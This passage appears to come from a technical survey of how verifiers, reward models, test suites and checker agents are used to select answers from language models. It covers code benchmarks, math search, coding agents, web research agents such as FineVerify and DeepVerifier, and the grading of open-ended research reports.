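In October 2026, Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on HumanEval and 10 on MBPP. The link between a model's ability and the false positive rate was very strong, but it seemed to run the other way. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues counted how many of the accepted programs were wrong, while Iyengar counted how many of the wrong programs the tests accepted. Two hypothetical models, each writing 1,000 programs, show how both results can be true:

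| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

A larger share of the strong model's wrong programs pass the tests, probably because its mistakes are subtler, but it makes so few mistakes that its accepted programs are still more reliable. Better generators therefore raise the precision ceiling by less than they would if the false positive rate stayed the same. If the tests accepted only 2% of the strong model's wrong programs, 0.2% of its accepted programs would be wrong instead of 3%.

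For verifiers that give scores, the threshold partly explains why they accept a stronger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers to 500 MATH problems from two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same threshold for both, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about the number expected by chance. The larger model's answers apparently score higher whether they are right or wrong, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator should reset the threshold. This adjustment isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail a program.

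### When a verifier guides the search

A verifier can also score solutions before they are finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studied beam search, in which the generator writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores the unfinished solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. In the main comparison, the generator wrote eight versions of the next step for each surviving solution, and the search kept one in eight of all the candidates.

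Guiding the search with a verifier helped when the search finished only one solution. On GSM8K, a verifier that judged whether each step was correct raised success by more than 20 percentage points over one unguided attempt. But by 16 finished solutions, the guided search had fallen behind plain repeated sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by a verifier that estimated the chance of reaching the right answer lost its advantage over repeated sampling at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

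These figures measure coverage, so the loss happened before a final answer was chosen. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues analysed, the generator had produced one or more promising unfinished solutions at some step, but the verifier had discarded them all. Plain sampling doesn't discard unfinished solutions. Guided search can also keep solutions that share an early mistake, in which case 32 finished solutions may be little better than one.

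Guided search fell furthest behind on hard problems, where guidance ought to be most useful. With one of the models, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 24 on the hardest. When the researchers trained the generator and verifier only on the easier levels, it trailed by 33 points on the hardest.

The comparison favored guided search because it matched the number of finished solutions rather than the computing power, and guided search wrote about eight times as many steps for each finished solution. But the experiments used models with only 7 billion parameters and a search that could not backtrack. Methods that backtrack, such as VGB, can recover from a bad choice of step.

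### How should an agent divide its budget?

The labelled trial behind SPLIT, Iyengar's planner, usually consists of 32 attempts at each task. SPLIT uses it to decide how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how much or how strictly to check. Iyengar ran the trial on half of the tasks in each benchmark and scored SPLIT's choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of success each rule lost, on average, compared with the best choice in hindsight. (GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports.)

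| Benchmark and verifier | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | Always use the strongest model: 0.94 |
| MATH-500, judge models | 0.06 | One judgement per answer: 0.10; nine: 1.69 |
| GPQA, judge models | 0.02 | One judgement per answer: 2.58; nine: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge model | 0.33 | Fixed threshold: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

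The loss of 12 points on MATH exaggerates SPLIT's advantage, because few developers would insist on a model too large for their budget. One answer from the strongest model took about eight units, so the rule submitted nothing at the smallest budget of four units. With the same budget, SPLIT drew three answers from a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems.

On SWE-bench, when the agent had only one attempt per bug, rejecting every fix that the judge model scored below 0.5 lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a correct fix was rejected. A strict threshold helps only if the agent has more attempts. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

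An existing formula for dividing the budget beat SPLIT on two benchmarks, though by no more than 0.04 points. Always using the strongest model also beat it by about half a point on CodeContests, if larger models cost no more per token than smaller ones. The 0.33 for SWE-bench comes from a version that lets the verifier's accuracy vary between tasks. A simpler version lost 2.36 points, and one that chose between the two automatically lost 0.56. A developer who doesn't know which version to use should expect a result closer to that of the automatic one.

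The paper covers 26 models and 175 coding agents, but it used the agents to test only its predictions of coverage, because they did not share a verifier. Of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, 26 went unsolved by all 175 agents.

Iyengar also simulated rejection sampling on CodeContests. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as SPLIT's fixed plan while using 5% to 25% less computing power. Using the saved computing power on tasks that were still unsolved raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

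Checking answers can take more computation than generating them. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared two verifiers on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. Heimdall, a verifier that writes out its reasoning, needed over 50% more computation to check 32 answers once than the generator needed to write them. A small verifier that only outputs a score needed 2% as much as the generator. When the total computation was less than that needed to generate about 35 answers, the small verifier combined with a vote gave better results than Heimdall, and computation was better used to generate more answers than to write out checks.

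### Which steps of a long task deserve a check?

A coding agent takes dozens of steps to fix a bug, and any of them can be checked. In a preliminary experiment, *SWE-VERIFIER* compared checks at different stages, using an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7. At each checked step, the agent proposed five actions, a model scored them, and the agent carried out the one with the highest score.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Bugs fixed | Relative cost |
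|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checking the closing steps fixed only five or six more bugs out of 500 than using no checks. Each result with checks comes from a single run, and results without checks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, so the order of the success rates could easily be due to chance. The costs differ much more clearly, although they exclude the model that decided which stage each step belonged to.

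The main experiment is stronger evidence for checking selectively. The researchers trained a small verifier model to score the agent's first proposal and trigger alternatives only if the score was low. It intervened at 3.4% of steps and raised average success over repeated runs from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions weren't used to train the verifier, success rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude the verifier.

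Fewer checks can be better because an imperfect verifier also spoils good actions. For example, a verifier might turn half of the agent's bad actions into good ones but replace 4% of its good actions with bad ones. If 95% of the agent's actions are good, 100 checks repair 2.5 actions and spoil 3.8 on average. If only 60% are good, 100 checks repair 20 and spoil 2.4. With this verifier, checking helps only at steps where the agent's chance of a good action is below about 93%.

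An agent should therefore use its checks where it is likely to be wrong and where a mistake would be hard to undo. This may be why checking the closing steps worked well, since few steps remain to notice a mistake. Checks can also disrupt the work. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied proposals, success fell to about 70%.

In the same experiments, a perfect choice among three finished runs would have fixed 82.2% of the bugs with MiniMax-M2.7. When the model itself chose among three runs, it fixed 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost of a single run. It gained only 0.4 points over a single run, out of a possible 6.7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 1.7 out of a possible 8.0. Brown and colleagues found this gap between actual and perfect selection with a small model in 2024, and these results show that it also exists for much stronger coding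 agents, even with only three candidates.

### How flat are the curves?

Developers often choose how many samples to draw from a graph of accuracy against number of samples. If they pick the highest of 64 noisy points, that point is high partly by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, show how to draw a band around the curve that has a 95% probability of containing all of its true values. The developer can then choose any point after looking at the graph, and the guarantee still holds.

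Their method asks the model every question the same number of times, so differences in difficulty between questions don't add to the uncertainty. It makes two fresh sets of attempts at each question and selects an answer from each set. If each selected answer has probability p of being correct, the probability that exactly one of the two is correct is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 but about 2% when p is 0.99, so questions that the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, add very little uncertainty.

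Sarkar and Baichoo tested this method on 100 science, engineering and mathematics questions with a recent model, gpt-6-luna. Getting a band of about 3 percentage points on either side took 79,133 answers and cost $1.91, compared with 192,000 answers and $4.61 for a standard fixed design. The saving depends on the band being narrow. In tests on stored answers, the method always cost more than the cheapest alternative when the band was twice as wide.

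Two Llama models produced those stored answers, and various verifiers scored them, which gave 185 separate curves. Half of the curves were within about 3 points of their best value by ten samples. Up to 64 samples, none fell more than about 3 points below its peak, and neither did any of 32 further curves. Longer search therefore did not soon make answers much worse in these tests, although best-of-N can collapse if persuasive wrong answers get the highest scores. The falling curves in the work of Stroebl and colleagues come from subtracting a penalty for each wrong program.

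With gpt-6-luna, coverage rose from 73.6% for one sample to 96.0% for 64. Selecting the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability was correct 76.7% of the time, and a majority vote was correct 78.7% of the time. Based on the bands, coverage was at least 12.5 points above the success rate of best-of-64 on these questions. However, coverage can be high by chance here because the questions are multiple choice. Random guessing among ten options would produce the right answer at least once in 64 tries 99.9% of the time, so some of the gap between coverage and best-of-64 may be due to lucky guesses.

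### Which plateaus belong to the verifier?

Majority voting uses no verifier, but its success rate still plateaus as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. A hundred samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but that answer will win the vote only about 8% of the time, and practically never with a thousand samples. Across many problems, the success rate approaches the share on which the model's most common answer is right. Only a change to the generator or the voting rule can raise that limit.

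The rule for combining scores can also hold back an agent. Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 answers to each AIME 2025 problem. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time, the answer with the highest score 60.8%, and the majority answer 66.6%. They then used the same scores in a rule that distrusts rare answers. It picks the answer with the largest value of

average score − ½ ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of samples and n is how many of them gave that answer. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once with a score of 0.95 ends up with 0.08, while one that appears 12 times with an average score of 0.70 ends up with 0.57. This rule was right 69.1% of the time. The 8-point difference from best-of-N therefore came from the rule, since the answers and the scores were the same.

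In other cases, the verifier does set the limit. On 500 MATH problems, Iyengar found that selecting among answers that judge models had accepted gave a success rate of about 81%. Selecting the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave 86% with 4 samples and 93% with 64. Both methods chose from the same pool of answers, so neither the generator nor repeated sampling in general limited the judges' method to 81%.

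Replacing the verifier can therefore raise a plateau, but precision is still limited if the new verifier accepts some wrong answers. A verifier that is better on one subject may be worse on another. On the science questions in GPQA, selecting answers by Weaver's score was right about 43% of the time, compared with the 46% to 49% that Iyengar got from a single judgement per answer.

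## How do web research agents check the answers they find?

A web research agent has to check a candidate answer by searching the web again to see whether it fits the question, because there is no proof checker or test suite for a person, a date or a title. BrowseComp and similar benchmarks are useful for studying this because each question combines several conditions and has one short answer that researchers can check against a key.

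*FineVerify* quotes a question that asks for the full name of an author's husband. The author was born in the 1950s, died between 2015 and 2022, and started a publishing company in the year an East Asian country first sent a crew into space. The author also started a magazine with another author, who was twice nominated for a writing award in the 1990s.

The agent can easily find the year, 2003, when China launched its first crewed mission. But no search engine lists authors by the year they founded a company, so the agent has to try one name after another, and many will match some of the clues. A writer born in 1955 who set up a small press in 2003 looks right, and the agent will submit the wrong husband unless it keeps checking and discovers that the writer is still alive, or that the magazine's other founder never received a nomination.

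### How good are agents at this now?

Current agents answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. The first three are effectively tied, because BrowseComp has about 1,200 questions and chance can move a score by about 1.6 points either way. In 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%.

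Using several agents on each question still helps. R&D World (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5, which scored 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several, so the extra agents removed over 40% of the errors. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, where agents can come across them in search results. All these scores may therefore be somewhat inflated.

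The most detailed studies of how agents check their answers used models weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. But the studies measured separately how often an agent found the right answer and how often it then chose that answer, which a single benchmark score doesn't show.

### Why voting misses rare answers

A majority vote fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, but it can also fail when the wrong answers are scattered and the right one is too rare to beat them. Suppose an agent finds the right answer in one run out of ten. In four runs, it will find that answer at least once 34% of the time, but at least twice only 5% of the time. An answer that appears only once in four runs can at best tie with the others.

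*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* tested voting on a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. A single run of GLM-4.5 found the right answer 16% of the time. With 32 runs per question, at least one run found it on 67% of the questions, while a vote among the runs was right on 40.8%. So on about a quarter of the questions, the agent found the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one. With K2, at least one of 16 runs was right on about 34% of the questions, but the vote was right on only about 12%.

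In the same study, the researchers also tried making each run longer. Agents often stopped well before using up their allowance of searches, so whenever one gave an answer, the researchers told it to keep looking for alternatives. Doing this once raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 19% to 27%, and doing it several times raised Qwen3-2507's from 8% to 18%. Beyond a certain point, longer runs made the answers worse. The researchers think this is because models struggle to reason coherently over a very long run.

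### Sending a second agent to check

The study's verifier agent looks up each candidate and scores it, and the scores serve as weights in a vote. The table compares this method with adding more runs.

| Method | GLM-4.5: accuracy | Extra tool calls | K2: accuracy | Extra tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 8 runs | 35.7% | – | about 10% | – |
| Vote among 32 runs | 40.8% | about 560 | 15.2% | about 370 |
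| 8 runs and a verifier | 45% | about 100 | 18% | about 77 |

For GLM-4.5, the verifier brought about ten times as much improvement per call as the additional runs did. Part of the reason is that checking an answer takes fewer calls than finding one. The eight checks took about 12 or 13 calls each, roughly half the 23 or so that each of the 24 additional runs took. (The gap is smaller than in the study's overall averages, probably because the researchers limited each GLM-4.5 run to 50 calls.) But most of the advantage must have come from what the checks found, since a check can add new evidence, such as the fact that the author in question is still alive, rather than one more vote for some answer.

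With only 100 questions, the difference between 45% and 40.8% is about four questions and could be due to chance. The difference in cost is much larger, and K2 shows the same pattern.

A model that is good at finding answers isn't necessarily good at checking them. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long web searches, got 43% of the sampled questions right by itself, against 19% for GLM-4.5. But it was a poor verifier, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 check its answers. With 16 runs per question and a weighted vote, the combination got 69% right.

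Checking each answer several times and averaging the scores can also help. On BrowseComp-zh, this raised K2's accuracy from 31% to 36%. Averaging evens out random variation in the scores, but it can't remove an error common to every check.

### Splitting the question into conditions

A single score has to summarise many separate judgements, and a model may weigh them differently for each candidate. *FineVerify* makes the judgements explicit:

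1. A model splits the question into conditions that it can check one at a time.
2. The agent searches and proposes an answer.
3. The verifier looks for evidence on each condition and labels it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".
4. The answer's score is the share of conditions labelled "supported".
5. If the score is 1, the agent stops and submits the answer. Otherwise it starts another run, and when it reaches the limit on runs, it submits the answer with the highest score.

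The system scores every candidate against the same list of conditions, so the scores are comparable. If the same answer comes up again, it reuses the earlier score.

In the question about the author's husband, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly split "nominated twice for a writing award" into two conditions in the first step: a nomination for an award and a nomination for a second award. An author nominated twice for the same award would fail the second condition. The researchers found no other mistakes when they reviewed 60 questions that two models had split into conditions. They also reviewed 266 of the verifier's labels and agreed with about 96% of them.

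Accuracy depends heavily on whether a "not found" answer counts as a failure or a success. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, GPT-5-mini got 60.5% of the questions right with four runs when "not found" counted as a failure. When it counted as a success, accuracy fell to 50.5%, only one percentage point above the 49.5% from a single run.

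In a small sample of wrong answers from GPT-5-mini, the verifier labelled 43% of the conditions "supported", 52% "not found" and only 5% "contradicted". Few web pages mention, for example, that a writer was never nominated for an award, so the main sign of a wrong answer is missing evidence.

Wrong answers can still get high scores. For Gemini 3 Flash, the verifier labelled 81% of the conditions for wrong answers "supported", although that figure comes from only five answers. Some conditions don't help distinguish between candidates. China's first crewed mission took place in 2003 whoever the author was, so every candidate gets credit for that condition. *FineVerify* weights all conditions equally, so the mission date counts as much as the author's year of death.

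### Finding or choosing?

The researchers tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus and three benchmarks that use the live web. With four runs per question, GPT-5-mini's average accuracy rose from 59.2% to 67.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 71.3% to 76.9%.

Simpler methods came close to *FineVerify*. One gives the model all four solutions and asks it to write a final answer. This got 66.3% right with GPT-5-mini and 76.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Out of 564 questions, *FineVerify* got six more right with GPT-5-mini and one more with Gemini 3 Flash. A majority vote got only 60.1% right with GPT-5-mini, so switching from voting to almost any other selection method accounted for most of the improvement.

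The published percentages make it possible to work out where GPT-5-mini went wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions | Right answer among the four runs | *FineVerify* chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 200 | 122 | 121 |
| DeepSearchQA | 200 | 173 | 154 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 66 | 53 |
| GAIA-Search | 64 | 58 | 52 |
| Total | 564 | 419 | 380 |

The system got 184 questions wrong. On 145 of them, none of the four runs had found the right answer, and on the other 39 the system chose a wrong answer over a right one. Finding the right answer was therefore the bigger obstacle in this experiment. Recognising it was hardly an obstacle on BrowseComp-Plus, where even choosing the answer with the model's highest confidence rating gave a right answer on 119 of the 122 questions.

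The choice of method matters more when there are more runs to choose from. With 16 runs on BrowseComp-Plus, *FineVerify* reached 70.0% accuracy. A majority vote stayed close to the accuracy of a single run, and the other methods levelled off or improved slowly. Twelve runs of GPT-5-mini did better than a single run of the larger GPT-5.

Four runs without any checks cost an average of $0.41 per question, compared with $0.45 for *FineVerify*. The difference is small partly because *FineVerify* often stopped before the fourth run.

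### Why is the live web harder?

When at least one run had found the right answer, *FineVerify* chose it 99% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus but only 80% to 90% of the time on the three live-web benchmarks. One reason is that a verifier may not be able to see the evidence. For example, one question required checking whether Finland was among the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per million people in 2023. The OECD's page shows 2022 figures until the reader clicks on a different year, and clicking doesn't change the page's address. The verifier could only read the page as it first loaded, so it labelled the condition "not found", although Finland was the right answer.

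An agent may also depend on another model to read pages for it. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, a separate model summarised the search results. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini replaced K2 as the summariser, GLM-4.5 made about as many searches as before, but its accuracy fell from 19% to 12%. The verifier used the same search tool, so if the summariser omits a fact when the agent first reads a page, it may omit that fact again during the check.

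### Checking for familiar mistakes

A verifier can look for mistakes that agents often make instead of checking every condition. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built one such verifier, DeepVerifier, in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*. They first ran a research agent on 90 web tasks. Two annotators then compared the failed runs with human solutions and recorded 555 errors, which the researchers sorted into 13 types. The largest group involved finding sources, such as consulting the wrong page or relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors came next, such as concluding too early or making a claim without evidence.

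DeepVerifier uses this list of errors as a rubric for new runs. An average run in the study contained 8.2 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once, so DeepVerifier first summarises which sources the agent used and what it took from them. It then compares the summary with the list and writes up to three follow-up questions about suspicious steps, such as whether a page really contains the figure the agent quoted. A web agent looks up the answers, and a judge model scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the judge tells the agent what to do differently and the agent tries again.

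The researchers tested DeepVerifier and two simpler versions on 90 web questions from GAIA. The original agent had answered 48 of these correctly and 42 wrongly. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported.

| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model without web checks | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 57% |
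| Web agent without follow-up questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 67% |
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 76% |

The judge model caught obvious failures but accepted most wrong answers that sounded right. The web agent without follow-up questions tended to redo the whole task and was prone to repeating the original mistakes. DeepVerifier caught the most wrong answers, but it also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

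When DeepVerifier rejects a correct answer, the agent may replace it with a wrong one, which limits how much repeated feedback can help. The agent never retries the 12 wrong answers that DeepVerifier accepted.

On the full GAIA set, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from about 52% to 60.1% after four rounds of feedback, then slipped to about 59% by the tenth. On BrowseComp, it went from 5% to 10% after two rounds and ended at 9%. With GPT-4.1, the best gain on GAIA was only 3 points. Wan and colleagues found that the agent corrected fewer wrong answers with each round but kept replacing some correct answers with wrong ones.

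Wrong rejections matter more when the agent is better, as with the coding agents whose good actions a verifier sometimes spoiled. The best current models get about 90% of answers right on BrowseComp. If an agent that accurate gave 100 answers, a verifier with DeepVerifier's error rates would reject about 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 19 of the 90 correct ones. Verifiers based on current models are probably more accurate.

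### Pages that are wrong or copied

The verifier labels a condition "supported" when it finds a page with evidence for it, but the page may be wrong. One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for a mosque with an interior of more than 400,000 square feet, and the answer key names the Taj-ul-Masajid in India. Wikipedia gives its interior as 23,000 square metres, or about 248,000 square feet, but two other pages, including an architecture blog, give about 430,000 square feet. *FineVerify* found both figures and labelled the condition "not found". If it had opened only the other two pages, it would probably have labelled the condition "supported".

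The researchers revised the question to ask for more than 200,000 square feet, which fits both figures. An agent with a real user can't change the question to suit the evidence, so it has to decide which page to trust or tell the user that the sources disagree.

A second page that gives the same figure adds no evidence if the figure was copied from the first. Suppose a typical page gets a figure wrong 10% of the time. Two pages with independently derived figures would both be wrong at most 1% of the time, but if one figure was copied from the other, both would be wrong 10% of the time. An agent can't tell these cases apart by counting pages. It would have to trace the figure to its origin, such as a building survey.

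DeepVerifier partly accounts for the quality of evidence. It looks for signs that an agent relied on secondary sources, and can then check what the original source says. FineVerify gives a supported condition the same weight whether the evidence comes from an official record or a blog, though its developers suggest considering evidence quality in future versions.

### A second answer that also fits

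Checking one candidate can't rule out that another fits equally well. *FineVerify* submits the first answer that gets a full score, so it normally wouldn't find a second one. To look for such cases, the researchers turned off early stopping and checked every candidate for the 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They also examined questions where the official answer failed a condition. Two of the researchers reviewed each suspicious case and confirmed errors in ten questions.

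Six of the ten questions had more than one valid answer. For three of these, the answers were different forms of the same name, such as "Peaceful Valley" and "Peaceful Valley Gardens". For the other three, the answers were distinct. One question asked for a book about an addictive substance made from a flower, by an author whose collection was bought after 2000 with money from two people who shared a surname. The author was Barbara Hodgson, who wrote two books that fit, one about laudanum and morphine and another about opium, but the answer key listed only the first.

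The researchers corrected the ten questions before scoring *FineVerify*, which could have favoured it because it had helped to find the errors. They therefore tested it on another 150 questions without correcting any. Accuracy rose from 53.3% with one run to 64.0% with four, a similar improvement. If about 5% of the questions in BrowseComp itself are faulty, some of the answers marked wrong for today's best agents may be right.

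BrowseComp's questions are supposed to have only one answer, but users' questions may have several. An agent can keep searching after it finds an answer that fits, and ask the user for another detail if it finds a second. This takes more compute than stopping at the first answer.

A user may also remember a detail wrongly. One of the faulty questions asked about a journalist who left school a year after gaining admission, while the source gave "less than a year". *FineVerify* labelled that condition "contradicted" although the answer was right, so an agent that required a full score would have rejected it. Submitting the highest-scoring answer allows for one mistaken clue, but the agent can't always tell whether the mistake is in the question or its answer. If it tells the user which condition failed, the user may be able to identify which is wrong.

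## Why is open-ended work hard to grade automatically?

Anyone with the answer key can grade a BrowseComp answer in seconds, but people also ask research agents for work that has no answer key. Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the agent returns a twenty-page report with 200 factual claims and a recommendation. Two good reports could use different sources, stress different risks and even recommend different things. Programmers can run tests on code, but checking a report may mean tracing claims to their sources and recomputing figures, as Zhang, Han and colleagues note in *VeriHarness* (2026).

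### What does a grader have to judge?

| Question | Example from the bus report | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is each claim true? | The buses run 250 km on a charge | Often, if the evidence is public |
| Does the source support it? | The cited brochure gives 250 km | Usually, if the page is accessible |
| What is missing? | The cost of a new power connection at the depot | Only against a list of what belongs in the report |
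| Does the reasoning hold? | Another city cut its fuel bill by 30%, so this town will too | Sums yes, arguments only partly |
| Does it serve the reader? | The council can use it to decide before the budget vote | Only with knowledge of the council's situation |

A claim can have a sound citation and still be false. The manufacturer's brochure may say the buses have a range of 250 km, but they may manage far less on a January morning with the heating on. The judge model in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore judges each claim twice, once against the report's own citation and once against all the available evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object to checking citations alone because this skips uncited claims and misses cases where the cited source is outdated or disputed.

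*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, shows how an automatic claim checker typically works. One model extracts the claims and citations from a report, and a model with web access then checks each claim separately. The results show what share of the claims the checker could verify, what share it couldn't, and what share don't appear in the cited sources. This method works much better for a claim about last year's passenger numbers than for a forecast for 2035.

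Checking claims one by one can't reveal what a report leaves out. An agent could even raise its share of true claims by deleting everything it was unsure about, including points the reader needs. Claim-by-claim checking also doesn't test the argument that connects the claims. A report may be right that another city saved 30%, but wrong to expect the same saving elsewhere if that city's electricity is unusually cheap.

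### When most warnings are false alarms

Even for plain facts, an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose two of the report's 200 claims are false, and a checker catches 95% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it flags 1.9 false claims and 9.9 of the 198 true ones, so only about 16% of its roughly twelve warnings are right.

The result depends heavily on how many claims are false. The table compares this checker with a weaker one that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 8% of true ones.

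| False claims among 200 | Better checker: warnings | Share that are right | Weaker checker: warnings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 16% | 17 | 9% |
| 10 | 19 | 50% | 23 | 34% |
| 54 | 59 | 88% | 55 | 79% |

The weaker checker roughly matches DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to check research reports. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks follow-up questions about details missing from its summaries. With GPT-5, it correctly labelled 92% of the supported claims in a test set, and the published figures imply that it caught about 80% of the unsupported ones. Excluding errors the researchers planted, 27% of the test claims were unsupported, which corresponds to the last row of the table. But the researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the rate across whole reports was probably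 lower.

A better generator therefore makes the same checker's warnings less reliable, although the claims that pass become more reliable. In the example with two false claims, the better checker leaves about 188 claims unflagged, of which only 0.1 are false on average. A person who reads just the twelve flagged claims saves a lot of time, but an agent that deletes all twelve loses ten true claims to remove two false ones.

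If a second check of the flagged claims made errors at the same rates as the first check, but independently of it, about 2.3 warnings would remain and 78% of them would be correct. Two checks by the same model are unlikely to make independent errors.

Thorough checking also costs money. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for 200 claims. Checking ten related claims at a time reduced the total to $42, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Older checkers that relied on short search snippets cost almost nothing, but they rejected many true claims because they rarely found a single passage that confirmed the claim.

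### Experts miss errors too

Huang and colleagues also tested whether human experts could check the claims. They recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise who had published in the relevant field, and let them choose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among those to be checked, and planted an error in 120 of them.

The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, while someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 mistakes could have been about true claims, so they missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

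The specialists did much better as auditors. In each of three further rounds, they saw an agent's verdict and evidence and decided whether to revise the existing judgement. By the end, 90.9% of the judgements were correct. In the first round, the specialists corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes, and the agent misled them on only four claims they had got right. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had judged wrongly. This suggests that the improvement came from the agent's evidence and not from a second look.

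Experts spent over 400 hours in total on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, the bus report would take 85 hours.

Professional work takes less time to review than to do, but still a lot. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from tasks that professionals do in their jobs, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't better than a professional's. GPT-5's work was better 39% of the time, so a task would take about 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 355 minutes, only 12% less than without the model. (This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since many of the losing attempts were still usable.) Even if the model's work were always better, the expert would be only 3.7 times faster, because they would still have to review it. Developers therefore have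 a strong reason to automate the review.

### Reference answers

The reference answer for a report is another report on the same question, ideally written by an expert. It can help a judge model a great deal. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, removed parts of its judge's set-up one at a time and found that a high-quality reference mattered most.

Graders who compare a report with a reference can also easily penalise it for being different. If the expert compared electric buses with diesel ones, a report that makes a good case for trolleybuses may look like a digression. Some benchmarks save money by having a model write the reference. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as potentially circular, since a report could then score well for resembling what a model would have written.

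### Rubrics

A rubric lists what any good report should contain, so graders don't need a single ideal report to compare against. Sharma and colleagues had one person write each question and its criteria, a second revise them with the first, and a third review the result. This took over 2,800 hours for 2,593 criteria across 101 questions, or more than an hour per criterion. The criteria cover explicit requests, points an informed reader would expect without asking, synthesis, references, clarity, and how well the report follows instructions. Each has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors and irrelevant material.

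In the simplest scoring scheme, the score is

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. For the bus report, the criteria might be the purchase price (weight 5), the depot's power connection (4), range in winter (3) and a comparison with hybrid buses (2). A report that covers everything except the depot scores 10/14, or 71%.

A report can meet the rubric criterion "discusses range in winter" even if it wrongly says that winter has no effect on range. A stricter criterion would state how much range the buses lose, but the rubric's author would have to find the answer first, and a mistake in the rubric would penalise correct reports.

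A more detailed rubric doesn't always make automatic grading more accurate. *DEER* (2025) compared judge models' ratings of 45 research reports with ratings by domain experts. Splitting the rubric into many small items lowered the correlation between the two. Adding expert guidance specific to each task produced the highest correlation, probably because the guidance identified which details mattered.

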